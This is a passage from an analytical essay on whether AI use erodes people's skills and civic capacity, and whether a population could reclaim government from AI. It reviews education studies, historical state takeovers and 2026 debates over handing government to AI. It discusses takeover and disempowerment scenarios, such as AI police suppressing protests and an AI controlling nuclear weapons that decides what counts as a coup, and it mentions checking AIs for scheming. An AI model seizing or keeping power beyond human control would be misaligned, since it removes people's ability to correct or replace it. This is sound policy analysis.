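| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
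| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more. Still, the two who got 86 per cent had let the AI write their code, which suggests that people can delegate a task and still learn about it.

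GPT-4 often gave the Turkish pupils wrong answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave their assistant the correct solutions, and so incidentally tested whether a more accurate AI would do less harm. In their best experiment, 585 adults worked on fractions for about fifteen minutes. Those who had used the AI then solved 71 per cent of the last three problems without it, compared with 77 per cent for those who had never had it. An earlier experiment found a much larger gap, but its exclusion rules had removed more weak performers from the group without AI.

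Some of this drop may be due to mood. The AI disappeared without warning, and participants knew that their pay didn't depend on their answers. In the earlier experiment, those who had lost the AI skipped 20 per cent of the problems, compared with 11 per cent for the others. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make people less willing to struggle, but people may also just not feel like doing by hand what a machine was doing for them a minute ago.

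Some experiments have not found a loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had learned with AI got 62 per cent of test questions right on their own, and people who had learned without it got 65 per cent. The difference was not significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a serious loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who practised logic puzzles improved with or without AI. They seemed to improve less when AI help was cheap, but the evidence was weak.

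### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

Short experiments can't show what happens when people use AI for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for 30 months, as the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80 per cent. They compared the change in pupils' marks after taking up AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it. Homework marks rose by 18 per cent, and time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Within six months, marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Marks in the entrance exams for high school and university fell by about as much, but the full drop took two years to appear.

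The pupils decided for themselves when to start using AI. A boy who loses interest in school may hand his homework to a chatbot and also do worse in exams, which would make the chatbot look like the cause of his lower marks. The size of the effect is also a reason for caution, since a fall of 1.4 standard deviations would take an average pupil down to roughly the bottom 8 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks across subjects inflates this figure. By the more usual measure, they say, the fall is about half as large, which is still a lot.

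The pattern within the total is more convincing. About four in five AI users finished their homework suspiciously fast and with high marks, and accounted for most of the loss. The AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, even though they had not been better pupils beforehand. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also reports less study time and less learning, based on millions of interactions with a commercial maths platform.

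### Missing the machine's mistakes

The Turkish pupils' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and GPT-4 answered it correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Many pupils evidently copied its answers anyway. On a problem where GPT-4's reasoning was always wrong, the estimates of Bastani and colleagues imply that pupils with the chatbot scored about 9 marks out of 100 lower than pupils with only books. This shows that they relied on the AI too much, but not that they had lost the ability to catch its errors. They were still learning the topic and may never have had that ability.

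The programmers' results give more reason to worry, because the gap between those with and without AI was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Programmers need this skill to supervise an AI that writes code. So people who learn a job alongside AI may be worst at the part of the job that is left for them.

Even someone who can spot a mistake may decide not to mention it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI will have to defend that decision, so agreeing can feel safer. A housing officer would be in the same position.

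A more accurate machine also gives its supervisors less practice. Suppose an officer reviews 2,000 AI decisions a year. If 5 per cent are wrong, she has 100 mistakes to learn from. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, she has two, and she may well miss both after months of approving correct decisions. Her lost practice doesn't justify keeping a bad system, since applicants are far better off with two mistakes than with a hundred, but it is a reason not to count on her if a good system later goes wrong.

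### Hints instead of answers

A third group of Turkish classes used a version of the chatbot that had the solutions and common mistakes built in and was instructed to give hints but not answers. These pupils scored 127 per cent higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam. The hints removed nearly all the harm but didn't help the pupils learn more, although the pupils believed they had done better.

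Other designs have produced gains. Strömberg and colleagues cite a study by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a specially built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee. Pupils who had an AI tutor and had to get three similar questions right in a row after a mistake scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than pupils with ordinary software. The gain was mainly on the easiest questions.

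*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes what may be the most relevant result for citizens. In a trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures. The participants did the work themselves, with the AI as a coach, and the skill they practised is much closer to what a councillor does than dividing fractions is.

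Yao uses the term "formative friction" for steps that make people think before they delegate, such as stating a goal or comparing alternatives before accepting a recommendation. But people tend to avoid friction when they can. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27 per cent for hints or explanations. The people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who never had AI, though again they had chosen to learn that way. Knowledge at Wharton reports a similar problem in a chess-training study, where learners who could reveal a good move whenever they liked made the task too easy to learn much from.

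Pupils have some reason to prefer a hint to the answer because they will have to sit an exam, but a voter has almost no reason to work through the housing budget herself, since doing so will almost certainly not change who governs. If an AI adviser refused to tell her which party suited her, she would probably switch to one that would tell her.

### From fractions to public budgets

None of these studies tested voters, jurors or councillors, and there is little direct evidence of how AI affects political ability. The closest evidence comes from China, where Politics is a school subject. Strömberg and colleagues found the largest losses in the social sciences, especially Politics and Geography, where marks fell by 27 per cent on average. But marks in Politics measure how well pupils have learned the national curriculum. A pupil could know all of it and still be unable to tell a good budget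 from a bad one, or be unwilling to attend a meeting about it.

Citizens also get far less practice than the people in these studies. The Polish doctors had each done thousands of colonoscopies, while an American who votes in every national election from 18 to 78 votes about thirty times and seems to learn little from it. Most citizens therefore have little skill to lose through disuse. If an AI took over a town's planning decisions, the planners, the councillors and the few residents who go to meetings would lose some of their skill. Most other people would lose only a chance to learn, and many of them would never have taken it.

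Political decisions also give slow and disputed feedback, so people probably learn less from political practice than from maths homework, and have less to lose when it stops. They would also be slow to notice a loss. Teachers in the Chinese county did not notice one quickly even with monthly exams, which citizens don't take. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* explains that teachers usually see each pupil in only one subject, where a 20 per cent drop is not unusual.

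The experiments mostly tested knowledge and practical skill, with a little judgment. They did not test public spirit, and the participants were responsible to nobody for their answers. The effect on persistence might carry over to public business, because much of it is dull and people used to instant answers may not sit through it. But this is a guess based on an experiment in which people worked on fractions for fifteen minutes.

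Some lost skills may not matter. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers who use AI report learning new programming languages less often or less deeply, but getting better at designing software and directing AI. Citizens might similarly get better at telling an AI what they want. But a programmer can run a program to see whether it crashes, and citizens can't test a pension policy nearly as quickly.

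### Capacity dissolution

Yao worries about a broader problem than deskilling and calls it capacity dissolution. It happens when an institution goes on producing good decisions but the people who rely on them can no longer explain, challenge or repair them, even if every specialist has kept their skills. For example, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach knows why the rule takes the form it does. The applicant may have a formal right of appeal, but people no longer know how to use it. To prevent this, Yao thinks people must stay able to set goals, give reasons, contest decisions, refuse or redesign a system, and take part in shared practices.

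Almost all of this is argument. Yao presents the five capacities as a proposal about what accountable delegation requires, not as a validated scale. The school studies support one step in the argument, that results can improve while the ability behind them declines and hardly anyone notices. They don't show that the same thing happens to an agency or an electorate, or that each successful delegation makes the next one more likely. A benefits office could test part of the claim by asking caseworkers, before the AI is introduced and again two years later, to explain a sample of refusals and say what would have changed the outcome. An independent lawyer could then mark the answers.

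Yao's comparison between delegating to AI and delegating to representatives relies on the journalists, courts, associations and opposition parties that help citizens hold elected officials to account. The comparison is partly reassuring, because many democracies have lasted a long time even though most of their citizens have never drafted a law or balanced a public budget. But elected representatives are citizens too, and they get the practice that other people miss. A country with elected councils has thousands of people who have had to cut a service or explain a tax rise, and rivals who want their seats and so have a strong reason to look for their mistakes. If the country hands those decisions to an AI, it stops training both groups.

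## 2025 and 2026: whether a people could take government back from AI

According to the recovery argument, a people out of practice at governing would struggle to replace an AI that had failed. The benefit of practice would depend on what replacing the AI involves.

### Five steps to getting government back

People first have to notice that their government is failing. Enough of them then have to agree on this and organise. They also need the power to remove the government, and afterwards somebody has to keep the water running and pay the pensions. Civic capacity helps with all of this except the power to remove the government.

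| Step | What it takes | Does practice in governing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing failure | Reliable information, and the judgment to interpret it | Yes, unless the AI is too far beyond its subjects for them to assess |
| Agreeing on it | Sources that most people trust, and a willingness to listen to opponents | Yes |
| Organising | Freedom to meet, practical skills, and people who will take risks for others | Yes |
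| Having the power to act | Control of something the ruler needs, or a legal right that somebody will enforce | Hardly at all |
| Running things afterwards | People who know the work | Yes, though a fairly small number of them may be enough |

The residents of Flint, Michigan, could not get past the fourth step. Twenty US states can take decisions away from a local government in financial trouble and give them to an appointed manager, as LSE's *State-appointed managers are no better than local officials* (2023) explains. Flint was under such managers when lead got into its drinking water. From April 2014 to October 2015, residents raised concerns about the water, which the managers resisted, according to *Municipal takeover in Michigan* (2021). The residents' elected council could not overrule the managers, and more experience of juries or committees would not have changed that.

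### Why governments have needed their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could put whole countries in a similar position without ever seizing power. Elections give governments a reason to serve their people, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that governments can't function without the people they govern.

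Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials pushed them to become more responsive to their people. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse an order. Governments that need their people less tend to be less responsive to them. In what political scientists call "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, the government can pay off the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people much.

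AI could make every country more like a rentier state. A government could live on taxes from AI companies' profits, and replace its officials, police and soldiers with systems that never refuse an order. It might also predict protests and stop them before they grew. It would have ordinary reasons for each change, such as saving money or keeping up with rival countries. Elections might continue, crime might fall and services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment, because people would live comfortably but have little influence. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, the state would come to treat them as a nuisance, and people would struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

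The obvious remedies can make the problem worse. If people lose their jobs to AI and the state gives them an income, for example, they no longer support the state with their taxes, and the state can threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

Their case rests on history and reasoning about incentives, and it has some awkward exceptions. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So people can keep their influence after a government stops needing their labour or taxes, at least if they already have strong institutions. But in Norway human officials count the votes, and human soldiers and police obey whoever wins. If AI did those jobs too, votes would matter only as long as the AI respected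 them. This suggests that people could safely let machines do most of the country's work, but should be much slower to let them do all of its policing.

### Competence without power

Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe a loss of bargaining power, while the recovery argument is mainly about a loss of competence. A country could suffer either without the other. If AI police could break up any protest, a nation of experienced jurors and councillors would know exactly what was wrong but be unable to do anything about it. A nation that had never held a meeting, but still supplied all the government's soldiers and electricians, could bring the government down within a week and might then have no idea what to do.

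Some made-up figures show how the two losses interact. Suppose a practised people has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the five steps, if it gets through the ones before. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If an unpractised people has only a 60 per cent chance at each of the four steps that need civic capacity, its chance of completing all five is about 10 per cent, so practice roughly triples the chance of recovery. But if the chance of passing the remaining step, having enough power, is 5 per cent instead of 80 for both, the practised people recovers about 2 per cent of the time and the unpractised one about 0.6 per cent. Practice still roughly triples the chance, but the chance is so small that this hardly matters.

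### Italian towns under commissioners

Italy has about the closest thing in a modern democracy to Mill's good despot. Since 1991 its government has been able to dismiss a town council with mafia links and appoint unelected commissioners to run the town until new elections. The commissioners, who are experienced civil servants, stay for up to 18 months by one account and two to three years by another. The American Economic Association reports research by Alessandra Fenizia and Raffaele Saggio that found the towns' economies improved as a result.

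*Trust Issues* (Albertini and Ghisletta, 2025) compared 268 towns that had lost their councils in this way with 2,847 that had not. Turnout in provincial, regional and national elections fell by about 2 percentage points within a year and stayed down for at least six years. *Exposing Politicians' Ties to Criminal Organizations* (Daniele and Geys, 2015) had already found a drop in turnout at local elections.

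Two of Albertini and Ghisletta's comparisons suggest that news about the mafia put people off voting, not that a temporary loss of self-rule had broken their habit of governing themselves. Italian towns also go into administration for other reasons, such as the mayor's death or resignation, and turnout in those towns did not change significantly. Turnout did fall by about 1.5 points in towns next to the mafia cases, although those neighbours had kept their own councils.

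This null result is only weak evidence against the claim that people lose civic capacity when others govern them, because two years is too short for people to forget how to run a town, and turnout in national elections is a poor test of whether they have. The finding about the news is more worrying for the recovery argument, because noticing a failure can make people give up on politics when they need to organise. They may not have given up on each other, though. Albertini and Ghisletta cite a study by Buonanno and colleagues in which more taxpayers in the affected towns assigned part of their income tax to local voluntary associations.

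### Newark, Flint and Ohio

Newark waited much longer to get its schools back. New Jersey took them over in 1995 and returned them 22 years later (Superville 2018, *New Era of Local Control in Newark, N.J., After 22 Years*). During those years, the city's elected school board could do little more than advise.

Turnout stayed low after the board regained real power, though some people had hoped it would rise. At the first election after the change, in April 2018, residents cast just over 6,700 ballots, less than 5 per cent of registered voters and much the same as before, according to Chalkbeat's *Candidates backed by powerful coalition sweep Newark's historic school board election* (2018). A local organiser said many people hadn't heard about the change and would need time to learn why the board mattered. Turnout was still just under 5 per cent two years later, Chalkbeat reported, and was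 down to 3.1 per cent by 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Newark Public Schools, New Jersey, elections (2025)*.

Few people in Newark voted even after they regained control of their schools, but that doesn't prove the takeover had left them unfit for self-government. Turnout is low wherever school board elections are held on a separate day. A fair test would compare Newark's turnout with its turnout before the takeover in 1995.

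Evidence from Ohio hints at what happens when an elected body loses responsibilities. Charter schools there use public money but are mostly outside the elected school board's control, and Sawchuk (2019) describes a study of board elections as the schools grew. For each extra percentage point of pupils in charter schools, the number of votes cast for the board fell by between 2.5 and 4 per cent. Other elections seemed unaffected, which suggests that people lost interest in a body that had less to do, rather than in politics generally.

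Together, Ohio and Newark look like Macpherson's circle in reverse, in which participation falls when people lose power and does not recover when they regain it. But a correlation in Ohio and one elected board in New Jersey are weak evidence for a general rule about politics.

Some people also lose much more from a takeover than others. In 1967 most of Newark's residents were Black, but the school board had one Black member. A state commission recommended a takeover, and Black leaders supported it because they thought it might get them a say (Morel 2016, *Government takeovers of local authorities*). By the time the state acted in 1995, Black residents had political power and regarded the takeover as a threat. Latino residents, who had little power, gained seats on the new board and seemed to become more interested in school politics. Across all state takeovers of school districts from 1989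 to 2013, Morel found that the communities with the most political power beforehand lost the most representation. An AI government would likewise take practice in governing away only from people who currently get some.

Losing self-rule can even teach people politics. For *Power, politics, and participation*, Nickels (2016) interviewed 35 people in Flint and found that opponents of the takeover created new routes to political power during it, though this helped some residents more than others. In a policy brief for The Society Pages, Nickels adds that people had less access to decision-makers even after takeovers ended.

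Flint also had to govern itself again after its first state takeover ended in 2004. The returning officials quickly replaced the department heads who had helped the state balance the budget. By 2011 the city was broke and the state took over again, Bridge Michigan reported. The officials may have become worse at governing while the state was in charge, but Flint was also short of revenue, which makes a budget hard for anyone to balance. LSE reports that state-appointed managers generally do no better or worse than the local officials they replace.

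None of these places had to overthrow anyone to regain control. New Jersey chose to give Newark its schools back, and Italian law requires new elections. Residents could also vote for the state or national politicians who had sent the managers in. After a full handover to AI, there would be no higher level of human government to appeal to, so these cases give no evidence about the fourth step.

### After communism

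Communist governments ruled eastern Europe for over forty years, long enough that most adults remembered nothing else. *Associated with the Past* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2013) used 157 surveys from 1990 to 2009 to compare civic participation in 24 formerly communist countries and 42 others. People in the formerly communist countries took part much less, and the gap lasted.

Living under communism between the ages of 6 and 17 seemed to matter particularly. According to a summary of *Associated with the Past*, a weak economy after communism also reduced participation, but how democratic the country had since become made almost no difference. This is evidence against the hope that people will start participating as soon as they have a democracy, though Pop-Eleches and Tucker expect the gap in participation to close eventually.

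Their 2017 book found a similar pattern in people's opinions. The longer people had lived under communism, the less they supported democracy, according to the summary in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Communism's Shadow*. *The effects of living through communism*, a ZOiS interview about the book, describes these effects as surprisingly consistent.

This is the best evidence that a long period without self-rule has lasting effects. It is less clear that lack of practice explains them. Communist governments made people march in parades, join official organisations and vote in elections with one candidate, so people may have become sick of joining things. A mild AI government that required nothing of anyone might have a different effect, or none. It is also hard to separate the effects of communist rule from those of the upheaval of the 1990s.

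The same people had just brought down their governments. In 1989 crowds with no experience of free elections filled the squares of Leipzig and Prague, and several of the countries involved have been democracies ever since. Whatever these people lacked weakened their civic life, but they were still able to take back their government.

### Whether good rule would breed its own support

People who could remove an AI government might not want to. In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2025) asked whether people come to support democracy by living in one. They used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries and counted the years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. They then compared age groups within the same country, since a Chilean born in 1940 and one born in 1980 have lived under democracy for very different lengths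 of time.

Ten more years of democracy raised support for it by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation. Nearly all of this came from democracies that were doing well, as judged by economic growth, low corruption, peace and public services. Living in a democracy that was doing badly had no significant effect. For example, support rose in both Argentina and Chile after they became democracies, but more in Chile, which had managed its economy better and had less corruption.

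The effect is small. If people gained none of the support for democracy during 30 years of AI rule that 30 years of democracy would have added, their support would be 12 per cent of a standard deviation lower. That would put the average person where someone at the 45th percentile is now. The effect also wasn't confined to the young, so a restored democracy that performed well could win over fifty-year-olds.

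A successful AI government might build support for itself in the same way. The closest test is whether successful autocracies do, and Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that they do. They also measured support for having experts make decisions instead of the government, which is close to support for AI rule. Exposure to successful autocracy didn't increase that support either.

But Krishnarajan, Doucette and Andersen (2022), in *Early-Adulthood Economic Experiences and the Formation of Democratic Support*, found that it depends on how old people are at the time. In surveys from 97 countries, people who had lived through strong economic growth under an autocracy between the ages of 18 and 28 supported democracy less until they were about 60. This effect is small too. Growth 2.4 percentage points a year higher lowered later support by 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Even if an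 AI raised growth by ten points a year, and the effect grew in proportion, support for democracy would fall by less than 2 points.

Claassen and Magalhães (2022) also found that when governments did better or worse on growth, health care and violent crime, people's satisfaction with how democracy was working changed in some cases, but their support for democracy as a system barely changed.

These studies make it unlikely that a few good decades would turn a people against democracy, but it is harder to say how far they apply to AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people may learn little from the record of autocracies, either because they already have fixed ideas about what autocracies deliver or because autocracies hide their failures. Neither explanation has to apply to an AI government, which would be new and might publish accurate figures. It could also be far more successful than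 any autocracy in the surveys.

Supporting a government because it works is fine as long as the support ends when the government stops working. The finding about young adults is uncomfortable because the effect lasted however the economy performed later. People who were 20 in an AI's best years might still defend it at 50, even if it was failing by then, much as Mill thought the Romans put up with Tiberius because of Augustus.

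### Thirty years after a handover

A simple model gives some idea of how quickly experience of self-rule would disappear if a country handed its government over to AI completely. Suppose adult life lasts 60 years, from 18 to 78, and there are equal numbers of adults of every age. After t years, people who came of age since the handover, and so have no adult experience of self-rule, make up t ÷ 60 of all adults. After 30 years, that is half.

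The other half have less experience than adults had at the handover. Those still alive after 30 years of AI rule were under 48 when it began, and had on average only 15 years of adult life before it. Spread over all adults, including those with none, that is 7.5 years each, down from 30 at the handover. Average experience has therefore fallen by three-quarters, although half of adults still have some.

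People also forget. If they lose a fixed share d of their remaining capacity each year, the capacity left in the country, as a share of what it started with, is:

capacity left = (1 − t ÷ 60) × (1 − d)^t

This goes back to counting everyone who was an adult before the handover equally, however long they had been one.

| Years since the handover | No forgetting | 2% lost each year | 5% lost each year |
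|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 68% | 50% |
| 20 | 67% | 45% | 24% |
| 30 | 50% | 27% | 11% |
| 45 | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody has measured d for citizens, and the result depends heavily on it. At 5 per cent a year, the country loses half its capacity in ten years, when five in six adults can still remember governing themselves. With no forgetting, the same loss takes 30 years. The studies of doctors suggest that some lost skill may come back once people stop relying on the machine, which would make a high d less alarming.

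The model counts everyone who was an adult before the handover as a practised citizen, but most people get little practice, so capacity would not start very high. The model also leaves out what people learn without governing. Parents would still tell their children how things used to work, schools would teach history, and people would run clubs and businesses, so capacity would not fall to zero after 60 years.

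The model is too optimistic about the few people who know how to run a ministry, because most of them get those jobs in middle age. If nobody reaches senior office before 48, every former minister and head of department will be at least 78 thirty years after a handover. A country that needs only a small, practised group to recover could lose that group in half the time it takes to lose everyone else.

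### Peoples who had never governed themselves

If the model were right, South Korea and Taiwan would have had almost no civic capacity when they became democracies in the late twentieth century, because both had been under Japanese colonial rule and then decades of authoritarian government. More generally, if a people needed practice in self-government before they could govern themselves, no people could ever have started.

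This is a good reply to any strong version of the recovery argument, because it shows that people can become capable enough by other routes, such as school, work and campaigning against the government they have. But Kulveit and colleagues, who cite the same two countries, say the governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies two generations later. An AI government that didn't need skilled workers would have less reason to educate people, and people would have less to bargain with.

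New democracies have also had old ones to copy. Reformers could study abroad, hire foreign advisers and borrow whole chapters of other countries' constitutions. If only one country handed its government to AI, it could later learn from other countries in the same way, but if every country handed over government around the same time, reformers would have only written records to learn from.

### AI as teacher and replacement

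People who had forgotten how to govern could ask an AI to teach them. The tutoring experiments suggest that this could work well if the AI made them do the work themselves, and no earlier democracy had a patient tutor for every citizen. But learning would take time, so this would help more if the government was getting worse slowly than if it had suddenly become dangerous. People would also need a tutor that the failing government did not control, because that government would be a poor choice to teach them how to replace it.

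A people might not need to govern at all, because they could replace one AI with another, just as a town that sacks its rubbish collectors can hire another firm. The last of the five steps would then need much less civic capacity. The people would still have to notice the failure, agree on it and have the power to act. They would also have to choose the replacement well, which is difficult for people with no idea what good government involves.

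### A ruler that never fails

The bluntest reply is that a reliable AI may never need replacing, in which case this practice would be insurance against something that doesn't happen. The strength of that reply depends on how likely the AI is to fail. An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in any given year has a 6 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 60 years. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the 60-year chance is 45 per cent.

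People would struggle to know which kind of AI they had. Its good record would come partly from years when the state still needed its people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state might behave differently once it didn't. Someone who gives bad orders could also gain control of an AI that never makes mistakes, and it would carry out those orders just as reliably.

The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how much practice in government would protect people if AI rule failed. When people had plenty of power, practice raised their chance of recovery from 10 to 33 per cent. If the AI has a 45 per cent chance of failing, there is about a 10 per cent chance that practice will make the difference between recovering and not. With the more reliable AI, that chance is 1.3 per cent. Many people would think this protection worth having, since the alternative is permanent bad government.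 But if people have only a 5 per cent chance of having enough power, practice makes the difference less than 1 per cent of the time, even with the unreliable AI. A country that wanted to be able to change its mind would therefore do better to secure its power to remove the AI before turning to practice such as evening classes in budgeting.

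## 2026: the dispute over handing government to AI, and ways to keep citizens in practice

In 2026 several writers on AI argued openly for handing government to AI and set out conditions for doing so. Their plans range from leaving people nearly everything governments do now to leaving them nothing. The educative and recovery arguments therefore count against some plans much more than others.

### Handover with conditions

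In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He predicts that AIs will become wiser and more virtuous than people, and that events will move too fast for human decision-makers. Before a handover, he would want strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and he would want them to have stable aims but be willing to change their minds for good reasons. The AIs should first do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. For a while after that, people should make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

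Handing AI the low-stakes decisions first is sensible for safety but the wrong order for education, because inexperienced people can best learn from decisions where mistakes do little harm. A town that followed this plan would give the AI its parks and libraries first, though residents should keep control of those longest.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that handing government to AI would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives and that few people object to denying children the vote. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its effects. Defenders of the educative argument can accept this, since education is one of the effects they value. But he considers only how participation affects the quality of decisions, and not how it affects the people who take part.

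Most future minds may be digital, and Bentham's Bulldog reckons that handing government to AI could benefit billions of them for every human who lost a say. If that is right, the benefit would outweigh any plausible loss of civic education. But the calculation assumes that human governments would neglect digital minds and that AI would not. One of the essay's remedies is to give digital minds political rights. If they greatly outnumbered people, this alone would hand government to AI. Humans would still have their votes, but each vote would count for even less than it does now.

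Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe. The educative argument gives almost no reason to reject this version, because everything people have ever governed is in the solar system. They could go on running their schools and hospitals as before. But in the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wise AI to a beginner overruling the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and that comparison applies equally to human decisions about hospitals.

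If handover comes early, the essay recommends a legal process for humans to take power back, something like a constitutional convention. This answers part of the recovery argument by giving people the right to remove the AI, but they would still need somebody to enforce that right and delegates who knew how to govern.

### Who controls the missiles

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the handover in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use them to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are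 fully aligned, meaning that they have the values people intended, the countries hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while human leaders keep the "policy layer". A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

Citizens would lose almost no education if AI commanded the nuclear missiles, since hardly anyone gets to practise commanding them. The change matters much more to whether citizens could later take back power. An AI that controls a country's weapons can prevent a coup, but it also decides what counts as one, and people practised in governing would still lack the power to overrule it. Alexander says the AIs would go on letting humans make policy because they are aligned. Mill objected that under that kind of arrangement people would hold their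 liberties only by permission. Supporters of the plan can fairly reply that people already depend on whoever commands the missiles, and that human commanders have a poor record on coups.

The years before 2040 might change civic life more than the handover itself. In the scenario, AI can do most white-collar jobs, and each citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. People would have plenty of time for public meetings, but many would no longer have a workplace, where Pateman hoped they would learn to govern. They would also depend on the state for their income, which Kulveit and colleagues warned would weaken their bargaining power. Voters would have AI forecasts of which policies will work. These could improve policy a great deal, but a voter who simply follows a reliable forecast gets little practice in judgment.

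In an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*, Alexander defended a more complete handover. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control may serve them best. Alexander describes five versions of handover, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, he seems to favour the fifth, "God", in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would then have nothing left to decide unless the AI chose to give some decisions back.

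### Objections from consent

Ruxandra Teslo published her essay against handing government to AI when she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks. A man building AI at one of the large companies had told her that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he feared human extinction more.

Teslo objects that most of humanity has not consented to government by AI, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under it. She also doubts that people could ever establish that the AI was benevolent. These objections don't depend on participation making people more capable, because people would have the same right to refuse AI rule however little practice they had at voting or serving on juries.

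If a country approved a handover to AI in a fair referendum, Teslo's main objection would be much weaker, at least for the people who had voted. But they would still lose their practice in governing, and their children would grow up without any.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, comes closer to the educative argument, although his examples are about private skills. He recalls predicting that, partly because of AI, his artistic skills would always remain minimal. He also describes a friend who spent a couple of days prompting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to optimise a computer-assisted run through a Pokémon game. The friend had never done a run of that game before, but set a world record. If the educative argument is right, AI government could similarly produce excellent results without citizens getting any better at governing.

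According to Castro, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody may understand finance, politics or science any more. This is closer to the recovery argument, because people in that position could hardly tell whether their government was failing. But if the systems really are beyond human understanding, more practice on juries and councils would not help much.

Critics of handover also need an alternative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unwanted. But he thinks the other plans he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He believes the companies hope that people and wiser AIs will find a solution later.

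### The argument between the companies

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that some employees at Anthropic had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Rival executives already opposed the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro adds that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and had told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI might make decisions people no longer understood or controlled.

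Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A defender of the educative argument would agree with this second remark, though Mills does not report Amodei's reason for it.

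Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. So Amodei, like Mill, rejects the good despot, but he does so because such a ruler would lack legitimacy, while Mill worried mainly about the effect on the subjects.

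Amodei distinguishes governing from doing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation could save many lives. Without that distinction, his "never" would commit him to letting people run the ambulances even if they ran them badly. The distinction is clear enough for cars but much less clear in a housing office, where deciding which family gets a flat is both a task and a part of government. A state could automate thousands of such tasks, each for a good reason, and leave people little governing to do, and competition could push it to do so. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal was.

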